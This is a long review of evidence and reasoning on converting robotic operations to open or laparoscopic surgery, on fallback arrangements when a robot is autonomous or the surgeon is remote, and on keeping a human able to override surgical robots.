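Other studies also found worse outcomes after emergency conversions than after elective ones. Halls, Cipriani and colleagues reviewed 2,861 laparoscopic liver operations in *Conversion for Unfavorable Intraoperative Events Results in Significantly Worse Outcomes*. Patients had shorter hospital stays, milder complications and lower mortality after elective conversions than after conversions for unfavorable events during surgery. Fiorelli, Forte and colleagues (2022) reviewed 13 studies of keyhole lung surgery in *Did conversion to thoracotomy during thoracoscopic lobectomy increase post‐operative complications*. In one of those studies, a large American one, 5.5 percent of patients died after an emergency conversion, compared with 1.8 percent after other conversions.

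Fiorelli and colleagues also conclude that converted patients did no worse than patients whose surgeons had planned open surgery. But in one of the studies, 9 percent of 45 converted patients died within 30 days, compared with 2 percent of 91 patients who had planned open surgery. This gap was not statistically significant, but a study of that size could easily miss a real difference.

In one reported emergency that ended well, a stapler tore the main artery to a 57-year-old man's lung, and the surgeon pressed on the tear with a sponge for about five minutes without stopping the bleeding. The team then converted by extending an existing cut between the ribs, clamped and repaired the artery, and removed the diseased part of the lung as planned. The man lost 550 ml of blood. The purpose of converting is to control the problem and still finish the task, as the surgeons did here.

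Evidence from pancreatic surgery is mixed. *Impact of Unplanned Intra-Operative Conversions on Outcomes in Minimally Invasive Pancreatoduodenectomy* pools three studies of operations on the head of the pancreas. Patients were about four times as likely to die within 30 days after an unplanned conversion as after planned open surgery (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 7.7). But *Effect of unplanned conversion to open surgery on resection margins and complications*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies of the same operation, reports no link between conversion and 30-day mortality, even when the surgeon converted because of bleeding.

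The larger meta-analysis is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It mostly compares mortality between studies with more and fewer conversions, and we can infer little about individual patients from that. Only four of the studies, with 551 patients, allowed a direct comparison of patients with and without conversion. Their results are compatible with mortality being anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 7 points higher after conversion, and average mortality was only 1.2 percent.

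This research barely covers robot failures. Of the 719 liver conversions, only one was due to an equipment problem, and that operation was laparoscopic. Patients whose robots fail may well do better than these results suggest, because a console fault is unrelated to how ill the patient is or how hard the operation has become. For the same reason, conversions after robot failures would give the clearest measure of how conversion itself affects patients, but they are rare. At the failure rates hospitals have published, from about 1 in 678 operations at Saitama to an average of 0.9 percent, researchers would need records of 55,000 to 340,000 operations to find 500.

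### Does it help to convert early?

If conversions go better in stable patients, surgeons might do well to convert before an emergency. The best evidence on timing is from *Laparoscopic conversion in colorectal cancer surgery*, in which de Neree tot Babberich, van Groningen and colleagues (2018) analysed Dutch national records of 34,368 planned bowel cancer operations. They called a conversion early if it happened in the first 30 minutes and late otherwise. They counted a recovery as complicated if a complication led to more than 14 days in hospital, another procedure or death.

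For colon cancer, the odds of a complicated recovery were 35 percent higher after an early conversion than after planned open surgery, and 81 percent higher after a late one. These figures are adjusted for age, weight, other illnesses and several other factors. When late and early conversions were compared directly, the odds were 34 percent higher for the late ones. For rectal cancer the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance, and mortality didn't clearly differ for either cancer.

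The delay may not have caused the difference. In colon operations, complications led to 14 to 22 percent of late conversions, depending on the year, but at most 6 percent of early ones. Some hospitals also began with a quick look through the camera, without intending to finish laparoscopically. If they recorded the switch to open surgery as a conversion, it would have counted as early even though nothing had gone wrong.

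The reason for converting seems to matter more than the timing. Even after adjusting for timing, the odds of a complicated recovery were more than twice as high when surgeons converted because of a complication as when they converted because they couldn't see or reach well enough.

The converted patients also differed from the others before surgery. In the colon group, 30 percent of converted patients were obese, compared with 18 percent both of patients who had planned open surgery and of those whose laparoscopic operation wasn't converted. Researchers can adjust for obesity, which hospitals record, but they can't fully adjust for scar tissue. The Dutch records show whether a patient had had abdominal surgery before, but not whether it was a minor procedure or the removal of a length of bowel.

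Surgeons might convert earlier if they had agreed beforehand when to do so. *A risk-based framework to support conversion decision-making during minimally invasive left pancreatectomy* (Paiella, De Pastena and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "conversion point" for operations on the left side of the pancreas. Before surgery, the patient gets 2 points for being 61 or older, 2 for suspected cancer and 1 for a tumour of at least 35 mm. If a patient with 4 or more points then loses over 300 ml of blood, or the operation lasts more than 300 minutes, the surgeon should consider converting.

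Paiella and colleagues derived this rule from 2,127 operations at 43 Italian centres. Surgeons converted nearly 19 percent of the operations that reached the conversion point and 4.1 percent of those with a low score and neither warning sign during surgery. So the score helps to predict conversion, but it doesn't establish when surgeons should convert. In about four of every five operations that reached the conversion point, surgeons finished without opening the patient, so following the rule strictly would give about four patients an avoidable large incision for each one whose conversion came sooner.

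The 300-minute limit is probably also too late. Half of the converted operations had finished within 295 minutes, including the open part, so many surgeons must have converted long before the limit. The registry rarely recorded whether a conversion was urgent, so it can't show that converting at 300 minutes prevents emergencies.

Paiella and colleagues also report that conversion wasn't associated with major complications within 90 days, once they adjusted for age and for whether the operation was robotic or laparoscopic. But the difference in complications wasn't significant before the adjustment either (11.4 percent with conversion and 7.6 percent without). Death rates did differ, at 3.6 percent with conversion and 0.8 percent without. Of the converted patients, 56 percent had pancreatic cancer, twice the share in the other group.

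Hospitals can at least follow shared criteria. In *Risk factors of conversion to hand-assisted laparoscopic surgery or open surgery*, surgeons at several centres did small liver operations under safety criteria set in advance. They converted to open surgery or to a half-way method in which the surgeon puts one hand into the abdomen. The study had no comparison group without the criteria, so it can't show whether they helped.

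A better test would randomly assign hospitals either to use agreed criteria for conversion or to leave the decision to each surgeon. Researchers would then compare everyone who started a robotic operation, including patients whose surgeons never converted. This would avoid the confounding that comes from grouping patients by what happened during surgery. The test would also need an agreed definition of "early". In *From Scope to Scalpel*, Abdulaziz and Sharma (2026) consider timing a key influence on outcomes after conversion in liver surgery, but note that the literature defines it poorly.

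### Laparoscopy or open surgery?

After a robot failure, the surgeon can often choose between laparoscopy and open surgery, and there is almost no evidence on which is better. The three conversions in *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi* don't show which is better, because the surgeons chose laparoscopy after machine trouble and open surgery after an injury to a large vein. None of the three patients had complications afterwards.

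Indirect evidence favours laparoscopy in stable patients. In the Dutch records, the odds of a complicated recovery from colon surgery were about 30 percent lower when surgeons completed the operation laparoscopically than when they planned it as open. Some of this difference arises because surgeons choose laparoscopy for easier patients. But the smaller wound also helps, and a patient whose robot breaks down could still benefit from it if the surgeon switches to laparoscopy.

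Conversions from robotic surgery may also be more dangerous than conversions from laparoscopy, because the surgeon starts further from the patient. In the liver study, 7.7 percent of patients died after conversion from robotic to open surgery, compared with 2.6 percent after conversion from laparoscopic to open surgery. Pilz da Cunha and colleagues suggest that undocking the robot and scrubbing in may delay control of the bleeding. They call for robots that let staff intervene quickly, and for an experienced surgeon at the bedside.

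The delay is a plausible cause, but the 7.7 percent represents only four deaths. When 40 patients from each group were matched, three died in the robotic group and none in the laparoscopic group, a difference that could be due to chance. The matched groups still differed, with 13 emergency conversions in the robotic group and 8 in the laparoscopic group.

Robots may also change which operations surgeons convert. If a robot helps them finish moderately difficult operations, they will convert only the most difficult ones. In a lung cancer study, *Multicenter study comparing outcomes of robotic versus video-assisted thoracoscopic resection*, surgeons converted 5.8 percent of robotic operations, most commonly because of bleeding or to control a vessel. They converted 27.3 percent of video-assisted operations, more often because the tissue was hard to separate. A difference in deaths per conversion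 could therefore partly reflect the different reasons for converting.

Deaths per operation started are a fairer measure. In the liver study, about 2.5 patients died after conversion per 1,000 robotic operations, and 1.9 per 1,000 laparoscopic ones. With so few deaths, that difference means little.

### Postponing, stopping early and doing less

Before the first incision, postponing is often the best choice, as in the model. Hospitals do this in practice. Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise hospital reports of robot failures that led teams to convert or reschedule operations. Büdeyri and colleagues recommend testing the equipment thoroughly before surgery. If staff did these tests before giving the anaesthetic, they could postpone the operation without having anaesthetised the patient unnecessarily.

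Surgeons can sometimes abort after the first incision and return with a different method. *Robotic prostatectomy after abandoned open radical prostatectomy* (O'Connor, Koschel and colleagues, 2020) describes six patients whose surgeons abandoned an open operation to remove the prostate. Two highly experienced surgeons later did the operations with a robot. Open surgery is therefore not always the last resort, and aborting can give the patient a better equipped team. But this only works if the first surgeon stops while the patient can still safely go home.

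When a severely injured patient is too unstable for a long operation, trauma surgeons can use damage control. They stop the bleeding, often by packing the abdomen with cloth pads, and close off any leaking bowel. Then they cover the wound temporarily and send the patient to intensive care. A patient who has lost a lot of blood becomes cold and their blood stops clotting properly, and a longer operation makes both problems worse. Once staff have warmed the patient and corrected the clotting, usually within a day or two, the surgeon finishes the operation.

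In damage control after a robotic emergency, the team converts to open surgery to control the bleeding, then deliberately aborts the original operation. The same model can describe the decision whether to finish. Suppose finishing the operation would take 90 minutes and leave 6 points of harm, while packing the abdomen would take 15 minutes and leave 15 points, because the patient needs another operation. If the patient is cold and clotting badly, and each minute adds 0.3 points, the total harm is 33 points for finishing and 19.5 for packing. If the patient is warm and stable, and each minute adds 0.02 points, the totals are 7.8 for finishing and 15.3 for packing. The case for damage control in robotic surgery rests on this kind of reasoning and on experience with injured patients, who differ in many ways from patients having planned operations.

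The surgeon can also do a smaller operation than planned. Inflammation sometimes sticks the gallbladder to the ducts that carry bile from the liver, and a surgeon who tries to separate them may cut the main duct, an injury that can require major repair. She can instead remove most of the gallbladder and leave the part next to the ducts. Bile may leak for a while, and stones can form again in what remains, but many patients never need another operation.

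A smaller operation that leaves part of the organ in place can be better than converting to open surgery, because opening the abdomen doesn't separate tissues that have fused. If the robot has failed, the surgeon may have to convert to laparoscopy first and then do the smaller operation. Leaving part of the organ is a poor option for cancer, because that part could contain some of the tumour.

### Using a working robot to stop the bleeding

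If the robot still works, the surgeon may be able to repair a torn vessel without converting. Pilz da Cunha and colleagues note that robotic instruments make it easier to stitch vessels. Repair without converting is also possible in ordinary keyhole surgery. *A novel method for troubleshooting vascular injury during anatomic thoracoscopic pulmonary resection* (Mei, Pu and colleagues, 2012) describes a technique for unexpected vessel injuries, which occurred in 17 of 414 lung operations. The surgeon presses on the side of the tear with the suction tube, which also clears the blood, and then sews up the tear.

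*Reporting of patient safety incidents in minimally invasive thoracic surgery* covers 91 vessel injuries that surgeons reported to a French safety database. They converted to open surgery in 72 cases and controlled the bleeding without converting in the other 19. Those 19 injuries may have been smaller or easier to reach, so they can't show that repair without conversion is safer.

Suppose, in the model, that nobody can press on the vessel, that a repair with the robot takes 2 minutes, and that a successful repair leaves 1 point of harm. Total harm is 11 points if the repair succeeds and 31 if it fails, because the team then needs another 3 minutes to open the patient. Opening the patient immediately leads to 21 points, so the repair is worth trying only if it is more likely to work than to fail. If the repair took 4 minutes, even certain success would be no better than opening the patient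 at once.

Pressure on the vessel reduces bleeding and gives the surgeon longer to attempt the repair. During the attempt, the team can prepare to convert by having the open instruments ready and an assistant standing by with a sponge on a stick, so that less time is lost if the repair fails. Shehata and colleagues warn that delaying a conversion can increase blood loss and complications, so the team should agree at the start how long the attempt may last.

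Büdeyri and colleagues set out a "salvage strategy" for emergencies in robotic surgery, which includes rapid undocking and conversion, and regular tests of how well surgeons can seal and stitch vessels with the robot. They don't propose keeping the robot docked as a general alternative to converting, or say how a surgeon should choose between the two.

### What conversion requires of the robot and the team

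Staff must be able to open and remove every instrument when the robot has no power and its software has crashed. In one patient at Saitama, the release tool freed an instrument that was gripping tissue. The need for such a release follows from the way robots fail, so no trial is needed to establish it. Tests could compare designs, for example by timing staff as they release several instruments without a camera image. A release that turned the same way on every instrument would remove one possible mistake.

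The advice on backup tools is expert opinion. *When the Robot Malfunctions*, an article from the US association of operating-room nurses (AORN), recommends keeping the key that frees a locked arm within reach. It also advises staff to open and count a basic set of instruments for open surgery before every robotic operation, and to keep the more specialised vascular instruments nearby but unopened. Shehata and colleagues also recommend a spare camera for chest surgery, because the team can lose sight of the bleeding if someone removes the robot's camera too soon.

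Opening a set for every operation saves a minute or two in an emergency, but it gives staff more sterilising to do. If surgeons converted 1.8 percent of operations to open surgery, the average in the bowel studies that *Robotic Colorectal Surgery* reviewed, staff would have to prepare and sterilise about 55 sets for each one they used. A hospital could open sets only for operations near large vessels and keep a sealed set in the room for the rest.

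At least some of the ports should suit laparoscopy. The evidence is a single case at Saitama, where the surgeon had to finish laparoscopically through ports spaced for the robot. Designers can't simply copy the laparoscopic layout, because robotic arms collide if they are too close together. Experiments on models could test how quickly surgeons can start operating laparoscopically with different port layouts, and whether those layouts make the robot harder to use.

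Agreeing in advance on when to convert has somewhat better support. In most of the studies, patients do better after elective conversions than emergency ones. In colon surgery, they do better after early conversions than late ones. Confounding could explain much of both differences. The advice on how to reach agreement is again opinion. AORN advises the surgeon to review the contingency plan during the pause for checks just before surgery. Shehata and colleagues also recommend discussing conversion with patients beforehand, so that patients know it is sometimes the safest course.

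Criteria for a broken robot should be easier to write than criteria for difficult anatomy, because staff can count failed restarts and minutes. For a stable patient in the model, a 10-minute attempt to repair the robot carries a penalty of 1 point, and success avoids the 3-point penalty for converting to laparoscopy. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of working is more than one in three. The first restart may have that chance, but each failure makes it less likely that the next one does. During major bleeding, the same 10 minutes would carry a penalty of 50 points, more than twice the penalty for opening the patient immediately. So a team might agree on one restart if the patient is stable and none if the patient is bleeding heavily.

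Argento, Rendina and Maurizi (2026), in *Complex Thoracic Resections in the Minimally Invasive Era*, argue that surgeons should treat conversion as a planned safety measure rather than a failure. They recommend that each hospital plan where to cut and how to control the large vessels of the lung, and that teams rehearse the plan. They point out that the reassuring results after conversion come almost entirely from hospitals whose surgeons are skilled at open surgery. In a hospital without those skills, open conversion could leave patients with much greater harm, and the team would have more reason to postpone, stop at a stable point or keep pressure on the vessel until a more experienced surgeon arrives.

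## Who takes over when the robot is autonomous or the surgeon is far away?

The supervising surgeon takes over from a surgical robot that is working autonomously, but if the surgeon is operating from another city, someone at the bedside has to take over. In both cases, that person wasn't moving the instruments when the trouble began and may have to convert the operation immediately.

### How far autonomous surgery has come

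Robots already do parts of some operations by themselves, mostly on bone. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) describes ROBODOC, which follows a plan based on a scan to hollow out the thigh bone for a hip implant. In a comparison of 78 hip replacements, no thigh bones broke during surgery when the robot shaped the bone, and the implants fitted better on X-ray than when surgeons shaped it by hand.

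The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has operated on soft tissue, sewing together two ends of intestine in an anaesthetised pig. Its software planned the stitches and adjusted the plan as the tissue moved, and its joins were better than those of expert surgeons on several measures. However, it relied on fluorescent markers in the tissue for guidance, and the supervising surgeon could correct the robot's position.

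Researchers at Johns Hopkins University turned to gallbladder surgery for their autonomous experiments in 2025. To show how well the fallback works in such experiments, researchers need to report not just the success rate but also how often the robot corrected its own mistakes, how often a person stepped in, and how long the person took.

A supervising surgeon may also get no warning, like the driver of a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian. A bone-cutting robot has to match the scan to the patient's body, a step called registration. If the match is wrong, the robot cuts bone in the wrong place, and the cut can't be undone. According to *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026), current robots typically carry out their plans without independently checking the match. One automatic check failed in more than 6 percent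 of cases. People shown the match on a screen judged the size of errors better than chance, but not well enough for a surgeon to rely on.

No published study seems to have measured how long a surgeon takes to regain control from an autonomous surgical robot. Cho and colleagues review how surgeons can monitor these robots and intervene, and conclude that researchers have put much more effort into autonomy than into oversight. The nearest figures are about 3 seconds for drivers and 3 to 10 seconds for the operator of the bolting robot. A surgeon could easily take longer than either, because drivers have a familiar steering wheel in front of them, and the operator was expecting the fault and had no deadline.

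### How a robot can request help

If software could predict that the robot was about to fail, the surgeon could take over before it did harm. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on chicken and beef with a research version of the da Vinci. The robot had to grip a piece of tissue and move it into a target shape. A camera recorded the tissue's shape, and a neural network called DeformerNet proposed the next movement.

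The researchers trained five copies of the network on the same 11,566 simulated examples, all of which involved a soft box. Each copy started from different random settings, so the copies learned slightly different things. The robot followed the average of their five proposals. If the copies disagree, the situation is probably unlike the examples they learned from. For position, the researchers measured disagreement like this:

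disagreement = (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²) / 5

Each *d* is the distance between one copy's proposed position and the average of all five proposed positions. A second measure used the angles between the copies' proposed rotations.

Disagreement fell further after the first movement in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the size of this drop predicted success much better than the amount of disagreement, which was a poor predictor. Thompson and colleagues used 30 trials to choose cut-offs for the drop. If disagreement fell by less than the cut-off, the system requested help, and a person finished the task from the console.

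They then ran 40 new trials, half on chicken and half on beef. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of them.

| What triggered a request | Failures it caught | Failures it missed | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about position | 19 of 21 | 2 | 4 of 19 |
| Disagreement about rotation | 19 of 21 | 2 | 8 of 19 |
| Either one | 20 of 21 | 1 | 9 of 19 |

With the position trigger, the robot and the person together completed 38 of the 40 tasks, a joint success rate of 95 percent. The robot alone completed 19. Because there were only 21 failures to catch, the true share of missed failures could be anywhere from about 1 to 30 percent.

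Needless requests can also do harm, because they take a surgeon's attention away from something else, such as another patient. Thompson and colleagues therefore propose minimising:

missed failures + (chance that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere × needless requests)

If that chance is *p*, the position trigger scores 2 + 4*p* on these trials and the combined trigger scores 1 + 9*p*, so the combined trigger is better when *p* is below 0.2. It is probably the better choice for a surgeon who is supervising one robot and has nothing else to do, but it might not be for a surgeon supervising several.

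A more reliable robot would also change the balance. About half of these trials were heading for failure, so most requests were justified. If only 1 in 100 tasks were heading for failure and the position trigger's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the surgeon would get about 23 needless requests for every necessary one, and might start approving the robot's continuation without looking.

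The cut-offs, which the researchers had set on chicken, also worked on beef. They worked less well in a two-arm task in which a person controlled one arm throughout. In 10 trials, the position trigger produced seven requests, one of them necessary, while the rotation trigger produced only the necessary one.

The system decides after the first movement, so the request comes before the robot has moved the tissue far. That gives the surgeon more time, but the method can't catch problems that start later, such as a vessel that tears halfway through. The five copies could also agree on a wrong movement, since they all learned from the same simulated box. A surgical robot would need checks that don't depend on these networks, such as a force limit.

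A robot that requests help can hand over control gradually. Cho and colleagues describe a version of STAR that changed the division of control between robot and operator according to the system's confidence. Operators spent less time working than with purely manual control. But gradual sharing could leave a surgeon unsure who is in control, as can happen when a driver and a car share the steering.

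Thompson and colleagues didn't time the handovers. They plan to study handovers in both directions, including when people feel confident enough to give control back to the robot.

### When the connection slows or drops

In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a fibre-optic link. A remote surgeon controls the robot in the usual way, but the commands and images have to travel over a network.

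With a delay, the surgeon sees where the instruments were a moment earlier. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a surgical robot's delay should stay below 150 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 20 mm a second travels 3 mm in that time. With a half-second delay, it travels 10 mm before the surgeon sees the movement, which is enough to go through the wall of a vessel.

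Distance causes little of the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a console 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip. Congestion, video processing and the robot's machinery can add far more. They also make the delay vary, which is probably worse than a steady delay because the surgeon can't adapt to a changing one.

If the connection to the surgeon drops, the robot should probably hold still, as a da Vinci does after most faults, especially if an instrument is pressing on a bleeding vessel. The table shows one reasonable arrangement, which is a suggestion and not an established standard.

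| Connection | Robot | People |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than usual | Displays the delay and limits the speed of the instruments | The remote surgeon pauses any work near large vessels |
| Very slow or erratic | Stops following the surgeon's hands and holds still | The two sites discuss by telephone whether to wait |
| Lost | Holds still and sounds an alarm at the bedside | A local surgeon takes charge and starts a timer |
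| Restored | Stays still until the surgeon has lined up the hand controls with the instruments | Both sites confirm aloud who has control |

The last row is easy to overlook. The surgeon's hands may have moved while the connection was down, and if the robot immediately followed them when the connection returned, the instruments could jump.

A second connection helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first. Suppose each link has a 1 in 200 chance of failing during an operation. If the failures are independent, both links will fail in about 1 operation in 40,000. If the links share a cable, a power supply or a piece of software, the chance of losing both could be close to 1 in 200. The telephone line between the sites should be separate too, because the two teams need it most when the video fails.

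### What the local team must be able to do

In the chest drills, surgeons took an average of 132 seconds to reach the bedside after the decision to convert. A remote surgeon can't get there, so the local team needs someone who can take charge, remove the instruments, control bleeding, and either finish the operation or stabilize the patient.

A hospital whose own surgeon can do all that may still need a remote one, because the fallback can require less skill than the operation. A general surgeon may be unable to remove part of a pancreas but able to open the abdomen, pack it and close a leaking bowel. The patient could then travel to a specialist. Remote surgery is much harder to justify where nobody on site can provide that fallback, unless the patient would otherwise get no treatment.

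A lost connection also differs from a broken robot, because the robot may be working perfectly. If the hospital has a second console and someone trained to use it, that person can continue the operation with the same instruments, which is closer to a driver's takeover than to a conversion. But the standby surgeon can't be both at the console and scrubbed at the bedside. The console is the better place if the main worry is a lost connection, and the bedside if it is bleeding. For an operation near large vessels, a hospital might need two people on standby.

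The teams should also agree beforehand how long to wait for the connection to recover, because somebody watching a frozen screen will be tempted to keep waiting. As with restarting a broken robot, the limit should be much shorter if the patient is bleeding heavily.

### Two operations with a humanoid robot

Liang, Thareja and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used a human-shaped robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the robot from a console, so it wasn't autonomous. It held commercial instruments designed for human hands. A human assistant worked beside it, except briefly in the first operation, when a second humanoid held the camera and some tissue.

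The team set three criteria for conversion in advance. They would switch to ordinary laparoscopy or open surgery if:

1. the animal's circulation became unstable
2. the surgeon couldn't continue safely because of a poor view or too little room to work
3. technical limitations of the robot prevented safe completion.

The team didn't convert either operation. The second pig had a small bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which they controlled with suction and heat.

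| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon spent controlling the instruments | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times the team set up or repositioned the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

Two operations without a conversion are very weak evidence about how often one is needed. Even if half of all such operations needed converting, two in a row would avoid it a quarter of the time. The third criterion also left a lot to the team's judgement, because it set no limit on how often they could recalibrate the robot or how long a pause could last. Eight set-ups in one operation therefore didn't require a conversion. A limit such as "convert after the third failed recalibration" would be easier to apply under pressure.

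No clip applier fit the robot, so the team moved one of its arms aside, closed the duct and artery with hand-held laparoscopic instruments, and went back to the robot. This shows how easily a team might switch, although it wasn't a conversion in the sense used here because nothing had failed. The time from a clear view of the duct and artery to the last clip, including the switch, was about four minutes in the first operation and three in the second. The patient was stable and everyone expected the switch, so switching in an emergency would be harder.

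A humanoid also takes up less room than a da Vinci, which could help staff reach the patient. But a da Vinci's arms are built so that each instrument pivots around the small cut in the skin, whereas a humanoid needs software to calculate where the cut is and keep the pivot there. If that calculation is wrong, the instrument can push against the body wall. The animals' breathing and small movements of the robot shifted the pivot during surgery, and the team paused to recalibrate when it drifted too far.

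The robot was also slower and less accurate. Even with the console nearby, its delay was about 156 milliseconds, which is above the recommended limit, and distance would add to it. When it traced a circle 80 mm across, its path was typically about 10 mm off, while surgical robots in hospitals are accurate to about 1 mm. The researchers used a harness as a precaution, and a two-legged robot operating on people would need an emergency stop that didn't let it fall with its instruments inside the patient. Four people who worked with the robot rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

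### Does the fallback surgeon keep the skill?

A surgeon who nearly always operates with a robot gets little practice without one. At the bowel studies' average conversion rate of 1.8 percent, a surgeon who does 100 robotic operations a year would convert about two of them to open surgery. At Saitama's rate of one robot failure in 678 operations, the same surgeon would have to convert because of a robot failure about once every seven years. At the 1.8 percent rate, a trainee who takes part in 50 robotic operations has about a 40 percent chance of never seeing a conversion to open surgery.

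In the San Diego group's tests, eight junior and five senior surgeons moved small objects between pegs on a training board, using a da Vinci Xi and hand-held laparoscopic instruments in random order.

| Average result | Junior surgeons | Senior surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the da Vinci | 2 min 27 s | 1 min 18 s |
| Time with hand-held instruments | 20 min 34 s | 7 min 30 s |
| Errors with hand-held instruments | 24.8 | 8.6 |

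Without the robot, the junior surgeons needed about 18 more minutes and the senior surgeons about 6. The hand-held instruments had jointed tips, which may have been unfamiliar, and everyone had only about five minutes to practise with them. The experiment also tested laparoscopy, not open surgery, and didn't record whether the surgeons had once been better without the robot, so it can't show that robots erode skill. But it does suggest that a less experienced surgeon loses more time when the robot stops working.

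Some of these surgeons may never have learned the skill, while others may have lost it. Trainees need a minimum number of open operations before qualifying, and experienced surgeons need regular refreshers. Researchers could find out which problem is bigger by testing surgeons on a realistic model of open surgery and comparing their results with how many open operations they had done in training and in the past year.

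Airline pilots get little practice flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally flies there, and investigators identified this as one of the factors in the Air France 447 crash. But the crew also failed to recognise the stall, and more practice at steady hand-flying wouldn't necessarily have helped with that. Similarly, a surgeon may still be able to sew a vessel by hand but be slow to decide to open the patient, so training should test that decision as well as the sewing.

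Autonomy makes it harder to find someone who can take over. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss robots that could join tiny blood vessels, a task at the limit of what human hands can do. One reason to automate it is to let less expert surgeons offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, those surgeons can't supervise it properly. And if the task is beyond human ability, nobody can finish it by hand, so the fallback would have to be a simpler operation or stopping at a safe point.

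### Should a person always be able to override the robot?

The usual view is that a doctor must stay in control. Cho and colleagues point out that people remain legally and ethically responsible for an operation however much the technology helps. If the surgeon is responsible for what the robot does, it seems only fair that she be able to stop it.

Ficuciello and colleagues broadly agree, but argue that control has to be meaningful. They borrow this idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on isn't really deciding anything. A surgeon needs enough time and information to make a judgement and act on it. What this requires depends on the robot:

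- If a robot keeps instruments out of forbidden areas, the surgeon must be able to override it. She needs to check it more often if software drew the boundaries.
- If a robot carries out a task by itself, she has to watch more closely in soft tissue than in bone, because soft tissue changes less predictably.
- If a robot proposes a plan, she has to understand the reasons for it and compare it with the alternatives before time runs out.

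By this standard, a surgeon who needs 10 seconds to understand the situation but has only 5 has no meaningful control, even if the stop button works.

Ficuciello and colleagues then raise an exception, which they call speculative. When an aneurysm (a bulge in a weakened artery) bursts, the patient may need treatment from inside the blood vessel very quickly. If a robot could plan and carry out that treatment faster than people, waiting for a surgeon's approval could harm the patient. The doctor's duty to do what is best for the patient could then conflict with the demand for human control. For such cases, they propose a new level of autonomy, "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which the robot would perform one narrow task without human approval. It would fall between Levels 3 and 4 on the surgical scale. No robot had it when they wrote in 2019.

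Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* reports that ARPA-H, a US health research agency, announced up to $175.3 million in August 2026 for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

The argument depends on how much harm the wait does and how many mistakes the surgeon would catch. Asking for approval is worthwhile when:

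chance of a robot error × chance the surgeon catches it × harm of the error > harm per minute × minutes spent on approval

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time, a wrong choice does 40 points of harm, and the surgeon catches half of the wrong choices. Requiring approval then prevents 1 point of harm on average. If approval takes half a minute and the patient is losing 5 points a minute, the wait does 2.5 points of harm, so the robot should start at once. If the patient is losing 0.5 points a minute, the wait does only 0.25 points of harm, so the robot should wait for approval. Starting without approval therefore makes sense only in severe, fast-moving emergencies. The case for approval is weaker if the surgeon tends to accept wrong suggestions.

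However, this argument applies only to waiting for approval. A robot could start immediately and still let the surgeon stop it. Ficuciello and colleagues also consider this arrangement, with the surgeon able to veto the robot's plan within a short time. A veto harms the patient only if someone uses it wrongly. Removing it would require evidence that surgeons cause harm by stopping a robot that is right more often than they prevent harm by stopping one that is wrong.

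It may sometimes be better to remove the human veto. At Three Mile Island, the operators would have done better to leave the automatic cooling alone. In the Cruise crash, however, the car misidentified a collision and then did the wrong thing, and a person on board could have stopped it. A surgical robot could likewise mistake something harmless for a burst aneurysm and start treating it. The case for removing the veto is therefore strongest when the emergency is easy to identify, the treatment is hard to get wrong, and an interruption halfway through would be dangerous. For now, it seems better to have the robot start at once and let a human veto the treatment.

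It is unfair to blame a surgeon for what a robot does if she can't stop it. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that a surgeon may be responsible for harm if she neglected her duty to supervise and could have prevented it. If designers leave her unable to intervene, more of the responsibility should fall on the manufacturer and on the hospital that chose to use the robot. Patients should also know before they consent whether anyone will be able to override the robot.

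Remote surgery raises a more limited version of the same question. If the connection drops while an instrument is pressing on a vessel, the robot has to keep pressing without the surgeon's instructions. Few people would object to that, because holding still is simple and the bedside team can intervene.

### What the US regulator asks for

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit to sell a surgical robot. Medmarc, an insurer, believes it is the agency's first formal guidance on surgical robots, more than 30 years after surgeons first used one in the United States. The 50-page draft covers system stability and delay, instrument control, imaging, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

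The FDA draft applies to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It leaves out autonomous robots and remote surgery, where the fallback is least certain, although the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to both.

The FDA calls surgery remote if the console is outside the patient's operating room, whether the surgeon is in the next room or on another continent. The equipment may need similar tests in both cases, but in an emergency only the surgeon in the next room could be scrubbed and at the bedside in a few minutes. A rule about fallback should therefore depend on how long the surgeon would take to reach the patient.

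Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, RAPS reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Limiting the cybersecurity requirements may be reasonable for a robot whose console is a few steps from the patient. It would be harder to defend for remote surgery, where an attacker could cut the surgeon off from the patient by blocking the connection.

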